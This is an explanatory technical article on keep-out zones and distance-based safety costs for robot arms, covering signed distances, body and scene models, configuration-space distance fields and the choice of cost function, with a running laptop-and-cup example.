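# Keep-out zones and distance-based safety costs for robot arms

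## What is a geometric safety cost for a robot arm?

A geometric safety cost is a number that rises above zero when a robot arm is inside a keep-out zone or closer to a person or object than the designer allows. A keep-out zone is a region of space that the arm, or a named part of it, must not enter. Because the cost depends on positions, it can change without any contact, breakage or spill. The designer applies the cost at each time step and keeps it separate from the reward the robot receives for doing its task.

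Factories already use a similar but coarser method. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) describes safety scanners that stop the robot when something enters a "red" zone around it and slow it down when something enters a "yellow" one. Those zones surround the robot, whereas a keep-out zone surrounds the thing that needs protection. According to the paper, most industrial systems respond only after detecting a collision.

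### Links, joints and the end effector

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints. Revolute joints rotate, and prismatic joints slide (Haviland and Corke, 2022, *Manipulator Differential Kinematics*). The Franka Emika Panda, an arm common in research laboratories, has seven revolute joints. The list of joint angles at a given moment is the arm's configuration, usually written q. The gripper or tool at the end of the chain is the end effector, and the 3D space around the robot is the workspace.

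A keep-out zone is a region of the workspace, but the arm's motors turn its joints. Forward kinematics connects the two by computing the end effector's position and orientation from the joint angles q and the link dimensions. Stopping the calculation partway along the chain gives the position of the elbow or forearm. For example, if a planar arm has two 0.4 m links, with the first pointing straight ahead and the elbow bent 90 degrees to the left, the tip is 0.4 m ahead of the base and 0.4 m to its left.

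The Jacobian is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the end effector, much as forward kinematics converts joint angles into its position. Each column gives the end effector's velocity when one joint turns at unit speed and the others stay still. For the Panda, the matrix has seven columns and six rows, three for linear velocity and three for rotation. In the flat example, turning the shoulder to the left at one radian per second moves the tip 0.4 m/s to the left and 0.4 m/s backwards, while turning the elbow at the same speed moves the tip 0.4 m/s backwards. The columns change when the elbow angle changes. A safety program needs this matrix to tell which joint motions would bring the arm nearer to a forbidden region.

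Six numbers specify a gripper's position and orientation, but the Panda has seven joints, so it can swing its elbow to one side while holding its gripper still. The elbow can therefore enter a keep-out zone while the gripper stays well clear of it.

### What a vision-language-action policy outputs

A policy is a rule that selects the robot's next action from its observations. A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a language instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual design as an image encoder, a large language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the commands. Some of these policies also take in the robot's joint positions. By default, the *CogACT2* (2026) policy takes the instruction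 and four images: the current frames from a main camera and two wrist cameras, and a main-camera frame from one second earlier.

A robot's policy outputs a short list of numbers. In one of the test environments in *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), a Franka arm receives seven numbers fifty times a second: three for a change in the gripper's position, three for a change in its orientation, and one to open or close it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats its policy's outputs as velocities of the end effector, at 20 commands a second. Other policies command the joints directly. The policy in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) produces 14 joint and gripper targets for a two-armed robot, in chunks of 25 steps. Chunks make motion smoother, but the robot replans less often, so a hand that enters the scene halfway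 through a chunk may not affect the motion until the next one.

General-purpose models can now also generate end-effector commands from images. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no task-specific fine-tuning, succeeded on 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks. The best of the trained robot policies in the same comparison succeeded on 19.34%.

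None of these outputs is a distance, and the usual training does not involve distances either. Most vision-language-action policies learn by behaviour cloning (imitating recorded demonstrations), and the training objective measures only how well the policy reproduces the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrators kept away from laptops, the policy may do so too, but the objective does not require it. When the policy commands only the end effector, a lower-level controller works out the joint motions, so the policy also does not directly control where the elbow goes.

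### The laptop scene

One scene will serve as the running example. A laptop stands on a table in front of a robot arm that is carrying a cup of water. Coordinates are in metres from the robot's base, with x pointing forward, y to the left and z upward from the table top. A keep-out box covers the laptop:

- x from 0.40 to 0.70 m
- y from −0.15 to 0.15 m
- z from 0 to 0.30 m

A single sphere of radius 0.06 m stands for the gripper and the cup together.

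Suppose the centre of the sphere is at x = 0.30, y = 0 and z = 0.20. The nearest face of the box is 0.10 m from the centre and 0.04 m from the surface of the sphere. This 0.04 m is the clearance, the smallest signed distance between any modelled part of the robot and the keep-out region. It becomes negative when the sphere enters the box. The safety function h is the clearance minus a required margin, and a state counts as safe when h is zero or more. If the designer sets the margin at 0.05 m, h is −0.01 m, so this state is unsafe even though the cup is still outside the box and has touched nothing.

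The calculation used the region, the robot's shape, and the positions of both, and every geometric cost needs these inputs in some form. *PrismPlan* (Wu, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers the whole robot with spheres, gets their centres from forward kinematics, and represents obstacles as boxes, meshes or a stored map of distances. Lee and colleagues represent the tool as a box attached to the end effector, and vary the box's size during training so that the policy can handle different tools. Hu and colleagues enclose the end effector in one ellipsoid and the obstacle in another.

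The cost covers only the parts of the arm included in the shape chosen to model it. In the laptop scene, the model omits the forearm and elbow, so the arm could lay its elbow across the keyboard at zero cost. *WBAG* (2026) addresses this by protecting the whole arm and any object attached to it.

A simulator stores exact positions. On a real table, joint sensors and forward kinematics locate the arm, but the laptop has to be located some other way. Hu and colleagues ask a vision-language model to name the most critical obstacle, locate it in the camera image, and use depth measurements to place it in space. Their proof that the end effector will not collide assumes that these steps give the correct result. If the camera system places the laptop 0.03 m too far away, it computes a clearance of 0.07 m instead of 0.04 m, so h is positive and the cost is zero when it should not be.

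### Charging before contact and after it

A robot incurs a contact cost when it touches, pushes or strikes something. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated environments for safe learning, includes both geometric and contact costs. A robot incurs a geometric cost by entering a "hazard", which is an area on the floor, and a contact cost by touching or moving a "vase", which is a fragile object. Lee and colleagues use both kinds of cost when training a real arm. The arm incurs a cost of 1 whenever its body collides with something, and another cost of 1 whenever a corner of the tool's box comes within 0.025 m of an obstacle.

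The practical advantage of the geometric cost is that it gives the arm time to avoid contact. If the sphere in the laptop scene moves towards the box at 0.25 m/s, it crosses the 0.05 m margin 0.2 seconds before it reaches the box. At fifty commands a second, that leaves ten commands in which to turn away, while a contact cost would still be zero.

Contact costs need no map of forbidden regions, and they can reflect how bad an event was. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), for example, uses physical thresholds that include a force of 200 N, a bystander object displaced by 5 mm, a held object tilted by 15 degrees and a grasp that slips by 2 cm. A plain distance to the nearest obstacle does not reflect severity, because it is the same number whether the obstacle is a pillow or a person. Sifferman (2023), in *A Review of Scene Representations for Robot Manipulators*, points out that hitting a pillow may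 be acceptable if it avoids hitting a person.

Robots also have to touch things to be useful, and a cost for coming near any object would penalise every grasp. Lee and colleagues handle this with two modes. In one, the tool may make contact while it works. In the other, which is for carrying, the tool counts as part of the body and must stay clear. A person or another program has to choose the mode. In their pick-and-place example, the mode switches when a grasp-planning program finds a suitable grasp.

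### Four uses of the same distance

Engineers use h, or the clearance behind it, in four ways, and a good result in one of them says little about the others.

The oldest use of a geometric safety cost is as a term in the objective of a motion planner, which looks for a complete path before the arm moves. Early planners surrounded obstacles with an artificial "potential" that pushed the arm away. Sifferman dates the popularity of signed distances in arm planning to the 2009 planner CHOMP. *PISTO* (2026) also uses a penalty, which begins when one of the robot's spheres comes within a set margin of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues use one set of per-sphere clearances to derive both a yes/no collision test for planners that sample or search and a summed penalty for planners that optimise. The penalty is soft. In the laptop scene, an h of −0.01 m makes a path less attractive, but the planner may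 still choose it if the detour would add more to the objective than the penalty does.

The second use is as a cost in training. The policy practises, usually in simulation, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to reduce the accumulated cost. The distance doesn't have to be computed after training. Tayal and Nambi deploy their trained policy without a separate module to check its actions. This keeps the robot simple, but its safety then depends on what the network has learned.

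A safety filter uses the distance as a hard limit while the robot is running. When the policy's action would be unsafe, the filter changes it as little as possible. AEGIS, a filter built by Hu and colleagues, takes each velocity command and solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that satisfies a condition on h. This condition comes from the theory of control barrier functions. The policy needs no retraining, but the filter, unlike a trained policy, needs a usable distance at every step.

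Finally, a distance can be used to score a run without influencing the robot's motion. *BioVLN* (2026), which tests mobile agents in simulated laboratories, records the smallest clearance during a run and the share of steps within 0.5 m of an instrument. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies yes/no safety tests at every time step, including whether the robot keeps a collision-free margin, and any violation ends the attempt as a failure. Hu and colleagues let the attempt continue after a collision and report task success and collision avoidance separately. If a robot bumps a milk carton and then delivers the bowl, Hu and colleagues count a task success but Cui and colleagues count a failure, so the two success rates are not comparable.

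### The constrained Markov decision process

Training with a cost has a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process. It describes a robot that is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step yields a reward r and a cost c. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), following a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, states the problem as a search for the policy π that will

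maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected total reward over an attempt, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. In the laptop scene, the reward could be for delivering the cup to the far side of the table, and the cost could be 1 for every time step with h below zero. A budget of d = 2 then permits two unsafe steps per attempt, on average.

If the designer combines the cost and reward into a single score, they have to decide in advance how many delivered cups are worth one second over the laptop. If the two are kept separate, the designer only has to set a budget for how much violation is tolerable. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that one common family of training methods then adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget. A designer can also set several budgets. Lee and colleagues set separate limits for collisions,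 the tool region, end-effector speed above 0.5 m/s and joint speed, so that slow movement cannot compensate for entering a forbidden space.

*Physical AI* points out that a budget on expected cost does not guarantee safety on any individual run. For example, one policy might enter the margin for two steps on every attempt, while another incurs no cost on nineteen attempts out of twenty but carries the water through the box for forty steps on the other. Both have an expected cost of 2, and both satisfy the budget. A budget of zero would rule out both policies, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But a learning algorithm estimates that average from a finite number of attempts, and a rare violation may not occur in any of them.

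Many formulations also discount the future, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. This is mathematically convenient but an odd way to measure safety. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at t = 300 counts for about a twentieth as much as one at the start, even though the water would damage the laptop just as much. When attempts have a fixed maximum length, setting γ to 1 for the cost removes this distortion.

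## How is the distance between an arm and a forbidden region computed?

In the laptop scene, a single sphere stood for the gripper and cup, and a box covered the laptop, so computing the clearance took a couple of subtractions. A real arm has a more complicated shape, and camera data doesn't come as boxes. Programs therefore replace both the arm and its surroundings with simpler shapes, and each replacement changes the computed distance. If the computed clearance is too small, the robot stops or detours unnecessarily, and if it is too large, the program can miss a collision.

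### Signed distance to a box

The signed distance from a point to a region is the distance to the nearest point on the region's surface, with a minus sign if the point lies inside. For a box whose sides run along the coordinate axes, a short formula gives it. Let e be how far the point lies beyond the box's faces along each axis:

e_x = |x − c_x| − b_x, and likewise for y and z,

where c is the centre of the box and b is half its size along that axis. A negative e_x means that the point lies between the two faces that bound the box in x. The signed distance is

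sd = √(max(e_x, 0)² + max(e_y, 0)² + max(e_z, 0)²) + min(max(e_x, e_y, e_z), 0).

Outside the box, the first term is the straight-line distance and the second is zero. Inside, the first term is zero and the second is minus the distance to the nearest face. The laptop's keep-out box has its centre at (0.55, 0, 0.15) and measures 0.15 m from centre to face in every direction. Subtracting the sphere's radius of 0.06 m gives the clearance:

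| Sphere's centre (m) | e_x, e_y, e_z (m) | Signed distance of the centre (m) | Clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0, 0.20) | 0.10, −0.15, −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| (0.55, 0.35, 0.20) | −0.15, 0.20, −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| (0.80, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| (0.55, 0.05, 0.20) | −0.15, −0.10, −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.16 |

At (0.80, 0.25, 0.20), the closest part of the box to the sphere is a vertical edge, so the distance is measured diagonally. At (0.55, 0.05, 0.20), the cup is over the keyboard and would have to move 0.16 m to leave the box completely.

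*Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines the signed distance between two solid shapes as the separation minus the penetration depth. The separation is the length of the shortest shift that would make the shapes touch, and the penetration depth is the length of the shortest shift that would pull them apart. At least one of the two is always zero. If both shapes are convex (free of dents), the standard shortcut is to subtract every point of one shape from every point of the other. This produces a new convex shape, the Minkowski difference, and the signed distance from the origin to it equals the signed distance between the original shapes. When one of the shapes is a sphere, this amounts to inflating the other by the sphere's radius, which is why the table needed only a subtraction.

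An unsigned distance is zero whenever the cup overlaps the box, however deep the overlap, and it gives no direction for moving the cup out.

### The gradient and its kinks

The gradient of the signed distance points in the direction where the distance grows fastest, and its length is the rate of growth. Moving 1 cm straight away from the nearest surface point adds 1 cm, and no other 1 cm move adds more, so the gradient has length one almost everywhere, a condition called the eikonal equation. So a sphere with 0.14 m of clearance can travel 0.14 m in any direction before it can touch the box. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026), a motion-planning library that runs on graphics processors, uses the signed distance this way to check the path between two time steps, advancing along it by the distance available.

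The exceptions are points with more than one nearest surface point, where the distance has a kink and no single gradient. Inside a shape, these points form its medial axis (Coumar, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *foam*). The cup at (0.55, 0.05, 0.20) is on the box's medial axis because its centre is 0.10 m from both the left side and the top. Moving the cup slightly left makes the gradient point left, and moving it slightly up makes the gradient point up. There are no such points outside a single convex box, but there are some halfway between two obstacles.

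The nearest face may also be one the arm cannot leave through. If the centre of the sphere is in the middle of the laptop box and 0.07 m above the table, the nearest face is the bottom one, so the gradient points into the table top. Extending the box well below the table solves this.

To act on a gradient, a program has to convert it to joint angles using the Jacobian. The dot product of the gradient and a joint's column in the Jacobian gives the rate at which the distance changes as that joint turns. For example, suppose the two-link arm from the previous section is now working at a height of 0.20 m, with its tip at x = 0.40 and y = 0.40. The box is 0.25 m to the right of the tip, so the gradient points left. Turning the shoulder left at one radian per second moves the tip left at 0.4 m/s and increases the distance at the same rate. Turning the elbow moves the tip straight back, which doesn't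 change the distance at that moment. The gradient in joint angles is therefore (0.4, 0), with a length of 0.4 instead of one.

### Spheres, capsules, ellipsoids and meshes

Most fast planners cover the arm with spheres, because the distance to a sphere doesn't depend on its rotation. *MorphIt* (Nechyporenko, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that fits spheres to each link by adjusting their centres and radii, and adds spheres where coverage is poor. On the Panda arm, the average gap between the true surface and the nearest sphere was 4.8 mm with six spheres per link and 1.5 mm with 64.

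An average gap does not show whether the spheres bulge beyond the metal, which makes the computed clearance too small, or leave metal protruding between them, which makes it too large. Coumar and colleagues found that a hand-made Panda model with 59 spheres clearly left parts of the arm uncovered, so using more spheres does not guarantee safety. Nechyporenko and colleagues tested how such errors affect collision checks, using 100 random obstacles and 1,000 arm configurations, half of which were in collision according to a detailed mesh. They repeated the test for ten random seeds. MorphIt missed no collisions when its settings were weighted towards covering the whole volume. Two older methods also missed none, but they raised more than twice as many false alarms as MorphIt's balanced setting. The quick fitting routine in the first version of cuRobo missed the most collisions.

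False alarms can also make planning fail. In a test across seven cluttered scenes, planning succeeded 79%, 88% and 91% of the time with the three models that had missed no collisions, with MorphIt highest. MorphIt needed six spheres per link to get the arm through a narrow gap, while the older methods needed ten and sixteen.

A capsule is a cylinder with rounded ends, and it fits a forearm well. In Nechyporenko and colleagues' timing test, distance queries for capsules took 8.2 times as long as for spheres, and queries for freely rotated boxes took 174 times as long. One capsule replaces several spheres, though, which narrows the gap. Covering a cylinder 0.40 m long and 0.06 m in radius takes about six spheres of radius 0.07 m. At the measured ratio, a query for the capsule takes about a third longer than queries for those six spheres, but the capsule fits 1 cm more closely. Nechyporenko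 and colleagues conjecture that spheres do better when a model has to follow irregular links closely.

Ellipsoids are smooth and take few numbers to describe, which suits filters such as AEGIS, but they fit boxes badly. The smallest ellipsoid around the cube-shaped laptop zone is a sphere of radius 0.26 m, which extends 0.11 m beyond each face and encloses 2.7 times the volume. The cup at (0.30, 0, 0.20) is 0.04 m clear of the box, but its clearance from this ellipsoid would be about −0.065 m. The error is cautious, but it is larger than the required margin.

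A triangle mesh follows the manufacturer's design exactly, but computing the distance requires an iterative search for the nearest pair of points. Coumar and colleagues note that many meshes come straight from design software, sometimes with detail as fine as screw holes, and that some have gaps. A surface with gaps has no clear inside, so the sign of the distance is undefined. Replacing meshes with spheres made distance queries up to a hundred times faster in some of their tests, although yes/no collision checks in two common simulators took about as long as before.

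A neural network can also represent the arm, taking a point and a configuration and returning the distance from the point to the arm's surface. *BR-MPPI* (2025) trains such a network on sampled points with known distances, using one penalty for squared error in distance and another for any gradient whose length differs from one. *SAMP* (2025) reports training its version in under 90 seconds. Squared error is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size, so these networks do not tend to underestimate distances unless the designer subtracts a safety margin.

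Such networks return a distance for one point at a time. To find the distance to a whole object, a program can query many points on its surface and take the smallest result. If the region to avoid is a second moving arm, the number of points grows quickly. *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) instead trains a network on the configurations of both arms to return the distance between them directly.

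### One number for the whole arm

Clearance is the smallest distance between any modelled part and any modelled region, so omitting a part or region either leaves the computed clearance unchanged or makes the arm appear safer than it is.

With a 0.06 m sphere at its tip, the two-link arm has an end-effector clearance of 0.19 m. But its elbow is at x = 0.40 and y = 0, on the front face of the laptop box. If the forearm has a radius of 0.06 m, the clearance of the whole arm is −0.06 m.

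Ignoring a held object causes the same error. Suppose the empty gripper fits inside a sphere of radius 0.04 m, and the designer forgets to enlarge the sphere when the robot picks up the cup. At (0.30, 0, 0.20), the computed clearance is then 0.06 m instead of the correct 0.04 m. With a required margin of 0.05 m, h is +0.01 m instead of −0.01 m, so an unsafe state counts as safe.

Nechyporenko and colleagues tested the effect of a sparse body model on a contact task, in which an arm had to push a ball mounted on an axis until the ball had turned far enough. The original planner modelled the arm as three spheres at the wrist and fingertip, and planned motions in which the other links passed through the ball. It reached the goal in 20 of 50 trials, compared with 44 when 126 spheres covered every link.

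Testing a few points on each link, instead of its whole volume, leaves smaller gaps. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) encloses each link in a box and checks the eight corners and the centre. According to the paper, this check could miss an overlap along an edge or face. A post 3 cm wide, standing a quarter of the way along a 0.40 m forearm, would touch none of the nine points.

The minimum also introduces kinks. When the elbow replaces the gripper as the nearest part, the gradient jumps, which can make an optimiser or controller switch back and forth. A common remedy is a smooth minimum:

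softmin(d₁, …, d_N) = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βd₁) + … + e^(−βd_N)).

The gradient of the log-sum-exp smooth minimum is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate parts, with the most weight on the nearest part. The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum distance and is at most ln(N)/β below it, where N is the number of parts and β sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. For two parts at 0.04 and 0.05 m, with β = 100 per metre, it gives 0.037 m. With 60 spheres, the worst-case error at the same β is 0.041 m, nearly the whole of the 0.05 m margin. Raising β to 1,000 per metre reduces that error to 4 mm, but makes the gradient change between parts almost as abruptly as it does with the true minimum. Some versions divide the sum by N, so the result is never below the true minimum and can dangerously overestimate the distance.

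Wu and colleagues apply the same smoothing to the shapes themselves. For two polygons, they replace the exact signed distance with a lower bound built from distances to the straight edges. A similar bound for the laptop box is the largest of e_x, e_y and e_z. At (0.80, 0.25, 0.20), this bound is 0.10 m and the true distance is 0.141 m, but both are zero on the same surface. Wu and colleagues then smooth the maxima and minima in their bound, with an error that the designer can set. Their method needs no optimisation while the robot runs, but it covers only flat shapes.

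All these distances describe one instant. At 0.25 m/s and 20 checks a second, a gripper moves 12.5 mm between checks, and a fast arm moves much further. One way to account for this movement is to enlarge the robot model. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (Michaux, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a network to estimate the distance from an obstacle to the entire volume that the arm sweeps during a planned motion. This accounts for movement between checks but introduces errors from the network's estimates.

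### Boxes, voxels and learned maps of the scene

A designer who knows where the laptop is can specify a box around it, and the formula above gives the exact distance to that box. Convex hulls also allow fast checks. An object's convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains it, so it can include empty space and make the forbidden region larger than the object. The hull of an open laptop, for example, includes the air between the screen and the keyboard. That is fine when the robot is carrying a cup of water past the laptop, but the hull is useless when the robot has to press a key.

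Many systems build a distance field from depth images to account for objects that nobody has entered by hand. They divide the workspace into small cubes called voxels. In cuRoboV2, each voxel near a surface stores its distance in front of or behind the depth the camera measured, averaged over successive images. The program then marks which cells of a second, usually coarser grid contain a surface, and processes that grid one axis at a time to find the nearest marked cell for every other cell. Looking up the distance at any point then takes the same short time however cluttered the table is.

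Sifferman's review said that distance fields took so much computation to generate that arms used them mainly in simulation or in static scenes. The calculation has since become fast. On recorded images of a bedroom, Sundaralingam and colleagues computed a complete field from a depth image in 1.69 ms with 10 mm voxels and 1.52 ms with 20 mm voxels, compared with 12.68 and 2.97 ms for an earlier library, nvblox. The new fields identified 92.5% of true collisions at 10 mm and 97.0% at 20 mm, against 92.0% and 85.4% for nvblox. The new fields did worse with finer voxels, possibly because each voxel receives fewer depth readings and so is more likely to fall below the program's threshold for registering a surface.

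The camera is now slower than the distance computation. Sundaralingam and colleagues used 15 depth images a second on a real arm. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels almost 7 cm between two images, which is more than the laptop's required margin.

Coarse voxels can make the computed distance too large or too small. If a program treats the centre of a marked cell as the surface, the true surface can be half a cell diagonal away, which is 17 mm for a 20 mm cell. The cup's clearance of 0.04 m could then be computed as anything from 0.023 to 0.057 m, and h could have either sign. Sundaralingam and colleagues argue that grids much finer than 5 to 10 mm add little when the robot model consists of spheres 1 to 5 cm across, since the spheres are already approximate. Thin objects can disappear altogether. The group's faster marking method checks each cell at seven points, and a surface such as a laptop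 screen can pass between them if the second grid is much coarser than the first. Cells that no camera has observed count as free by default.

Held objects cause a different problem when the map is built from depth images. The program has to remove the robot from each image, or the arm would appear as an obstacle to itself. Sundaralingam and colleagues do this by projecting the robot's sphere model into the image. If the model omits a held cup, the cup stays in the image and enters the map as an obstacle touching the fingers.

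Networks can also learn the scene's distance field. Sifferman describes one, trained on a million simulated examples, that takes a map of occupied cells and a point and predicts a collision cost close to the signed distance. It worked in real time with real depth cameras, but it lacks the theoretical collision-avoidance guarantees that other methods offer.

### Distance in joint angles

Using up the same clearance in metres can take very different joint movements. If an arm is stretched out to 0.8 m, a shoulder turn of about 3 degrees uses up 0.04 m of clearance at the tip, while a point on the arm 0.2 m from the shoulder needs a turn of about 11 degrees. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) makes the general point that workspace clearance works well for avoiding collisions but does not measure how far the current configuration is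 from a collision.

A configuration-space distance field does measure this. Li, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Configuration Space Distance Fields for Manipulation Planning*, define the distance from a configuration q to contact with a point p as

f(p, q) = the smallest ‖q − q′‖ over all configurations q′ in which the arm's surface touches p.

This distance is in radians. For an obstacle made of many points, the program takes the smallest distance to any of them. The gradient with respect to the joint angles has length one almost everywhere, so it does not shrink where the workspace gradient does. For example, when the two-link arm is stretched straight towards an obstacle, turning either joint moves the tip sideways, so the workspace gradient, converted to joint angles, is zero. An optimiser that follows the workspace gradient then has no direction in which to move.

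Searching for contact configurations while the robot runs takes 1 to 10 seconds per scene, so Li, Chi and colleagues compute them in advance for a grid of points and train a network on the results. A batch of 1,000 queries takes 0.58 ms on a graphics processor. With a simulated seven-joint Franka arm and four optimisation solvers, planning succeeded in 91% to 93% of trials using joint-space distance and in 38% to 51% using workspace distance. These rates exclude trials in which every method failed. The advantage of joint-space distance was smaller with two other planning methods, where the success rates were 88% against 74% and 48% against 38%.

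The network is less precise than a good sphere model. When Li, Chi and colleagues used its gradient to move the arm into contact with a chosen point, the arm's surface was on average 5 cm from the point after one step and about 1.4 cm after three. An error of 1.4 cm is more than a quarter of the margin required around the laptop.

Distances are harder to estimate accurately for arms with more joints. *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) divides the arm into main joints and wrist joints. For each of a set of main-joint positions, it computes how far the main joints would have to turn to get there and how far the wrist would then have to turn to reach contact. It combines the two movements by Pythagoras' theorem and keeps the smallest total. For example, turns of 0.3 rad in a main joint and 0.4 rad in the wrist give a total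 of 0.5 rad. *CSSDF-Net* (2026) includes collisions between the arm's own links in the same distance field by treating them as contact with a virtual point beyond the arm's reach.

Measuring distance in radians of joint rotation also treats equal turns of the wrist and shoulder as the same distance, although the shoulder moves the entire arm. *A Riemannian Take on Distance Fields and Geodesic Flows in Robotics* (2024) uses a more general measure, in which the length of a movement can depend on the joint and on the arm's current configuration.

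Joint-space distance cannot directly express a rule such as "stay 0.05 m from the laptop", because that rule is in metres. Joint-space distance and distance in metres agree only at contact, where both are zero. A designer can instead enlarge the box around the laptop by 0.05 m on every side and compute the joint-space distance to the larger box.

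## How does a distance become a cost?

The designer needs a function that converts the robot's clearance into a cost. The choice of function determines whether an optimiser can compute which way to move the arm, and how much a violation counts relative to finishing the task.

### The main cost functions

In this table, s is the clearance, m is the required margin and k is a constant. The slope is how much the cost rises per metre of clearance lost.

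| Cost | Formula | Slope beyond the margin | Slope within the margin | Slope inside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry indicator | 1 if s < 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penetration depth | max(0, −s) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − s) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CHOMP's piecewise quadratic | (m − s)²/(2m) if 0 ≤ s ≤ m; m/2 − s if s < 0; otherwise 0 | 0 | grows from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Khatib's repulsive potential | ½k(1/s − 1/m)² if 0 < s ≤ m; 0 if s > m | 0 | grows from 0 without limit | undefined |

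Suppose the cup crosses the laptop zone along y, at x = 0.55 and z = 0.20, with a margin of 0.05 m. On the way in, the costs are:

| y (m) | Clearance (m) | Indicator | Penetration depth | Hinge | CHOMP | Khatib, k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.22 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | −0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.085 | undefined |
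| 0 | −0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.185 | undefined |

The indicator has no slope anywhere, so it gives no guidance to a planner that follows gradients. Methods that try many motions and compare their total costs can still use it. *Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation* (2024) uses such a planner, with a cost that adds a weighted indicator to the distance from the goal. Reinforcement learning also compares attempts. Tayal and Nambi tested for ShieldVLA whether a graded signal trains a better policy.

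Penetration depth distinguishes a graze from a deep intrusion and gives a direction out, but only once the arm is inside. The hinge gives a direction as soon as the arm enters the margin, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 there, which can cause problems for an optimiser. *CHOMP* (Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell) presents the hinge as the simplest choice and the piecewise quadratic as a smoother version. *Batch and Incremental Kinodynamic Motion Planning using Dynamic Factor Graphs* (Xie and Dellaert, 2020) describes the planner GPMP2 as squaring the hinge. This also removes the jump in slope, but the slope keeps growing with depth.

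An older approach is the repulsive potential. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) treated the arm as moving in a field of forces, with the goal attracting it and obstacles repelling it, and ran the method on a PUMA 560 industrial arm. The potential tends to infinity at the obstacle's surface, so in theory the arm never reaches it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives the same formula. If a measurement error or a long time step puts the arm inside the obstacle anyway, the distance s becomes negative and the cost falls as the arm goes deeper, so the "repulsive" force pulls it further in.

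Some recent methods mix these shapes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes Net based highbrid Monte Carlo Optimization for Redundant Manipulator*, keep CHOMP's quadratic within the margin and make the cost infinite inside the obstacle. An infinite cost has no useful slope, but their planner doesn't need one there because it draws random samples. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a penalty proportional to 1/(s + ε) for each point of the end effector within the margin, where ε is a small constant that keeps the penalty finite. With a margin of 0.05 m, the penalty jumps from 0 to about 20 times its weight at the edge of the margin and rises as the point gets closer to the obstacle. According to the paper, this encourages collision-free behaviour but doesn't formally guarantee it.

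A designer can apply any of these functions to the arm's smallest clearance, or apply it to the clearance of each part and add up the results. Ratliff and colleagues add up the results for ten points on each link. The sum doesn't jump when a different part becomes the nearest one. However, doubling the number of points doubles the cost of the same violation, unless each point is weighted by the length of arm it represents.

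### Why a faster crossing can cost less

During the crossing, the sphere overlaps the laptop box from y = 0.21 to y = −0.21, a distance of 0.42 m. At 0.25 m/s this takes 1.68 seconds. With 20 checks a second, the indicator adds up to about 34. At 0.5 m/s it adds up to about 17, although the cup follows the same path. A graded cost has the same problem, with the summed penetration depth falling from about 3.3 to 1.7. An optimiser can therefore halve the cost of a violation by doubling the speed, which if anything makes the violation more dangerous.

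Ratliff and colleagues remove this incentive by multiplying each point's cost by its speed through the workspace. Speed times the length of a time step is distance travelled, so the total depends on the path, not the timing. In the laptop scene, the slow crossing has 34 violating steps of 0.0125 m and the fast one has 17 steps of 0.025 m. Both total 0.425, which differs from the 0.42 m of overlap only because of rounding to whole steps. The later journal article, *CHOMP* (2013), calls this property invariance to reparametrisation. In practice, the program averages the costs of each pair of consecutive points and multiplies by the distance between them.

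The weighting also changes the gradient. Sliding a point forwards or backwards along the path changes only the timing, so the part of the gradient along the direction of motion drops out. For most of the laptop crossing, the nearest face is the left or right side of the box and the distance gradient points straight along the path, so those stretches give the planner no direction. In the middle 0.10 m, the top face is nearest, so the gradient points up and the planner lifts that part of the path. CHOMP then spreads the lift over the rest of the path to keep the motion smooth. When Ratliff and colleagues turned off this spreading, the planner could not pull the arm free of obstacles.

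Speed weighting assigns no cost to a stationary arm, which is a drawback outside path planning. A planner has to get from a given start to a given goal, so it gains nothing by stopping in the zone. A learned policy may be free to stop anywhere, so it could hold the water above the keyboard indefinitely at no cost. For such a policy, the designer would also need to add a cost for time.

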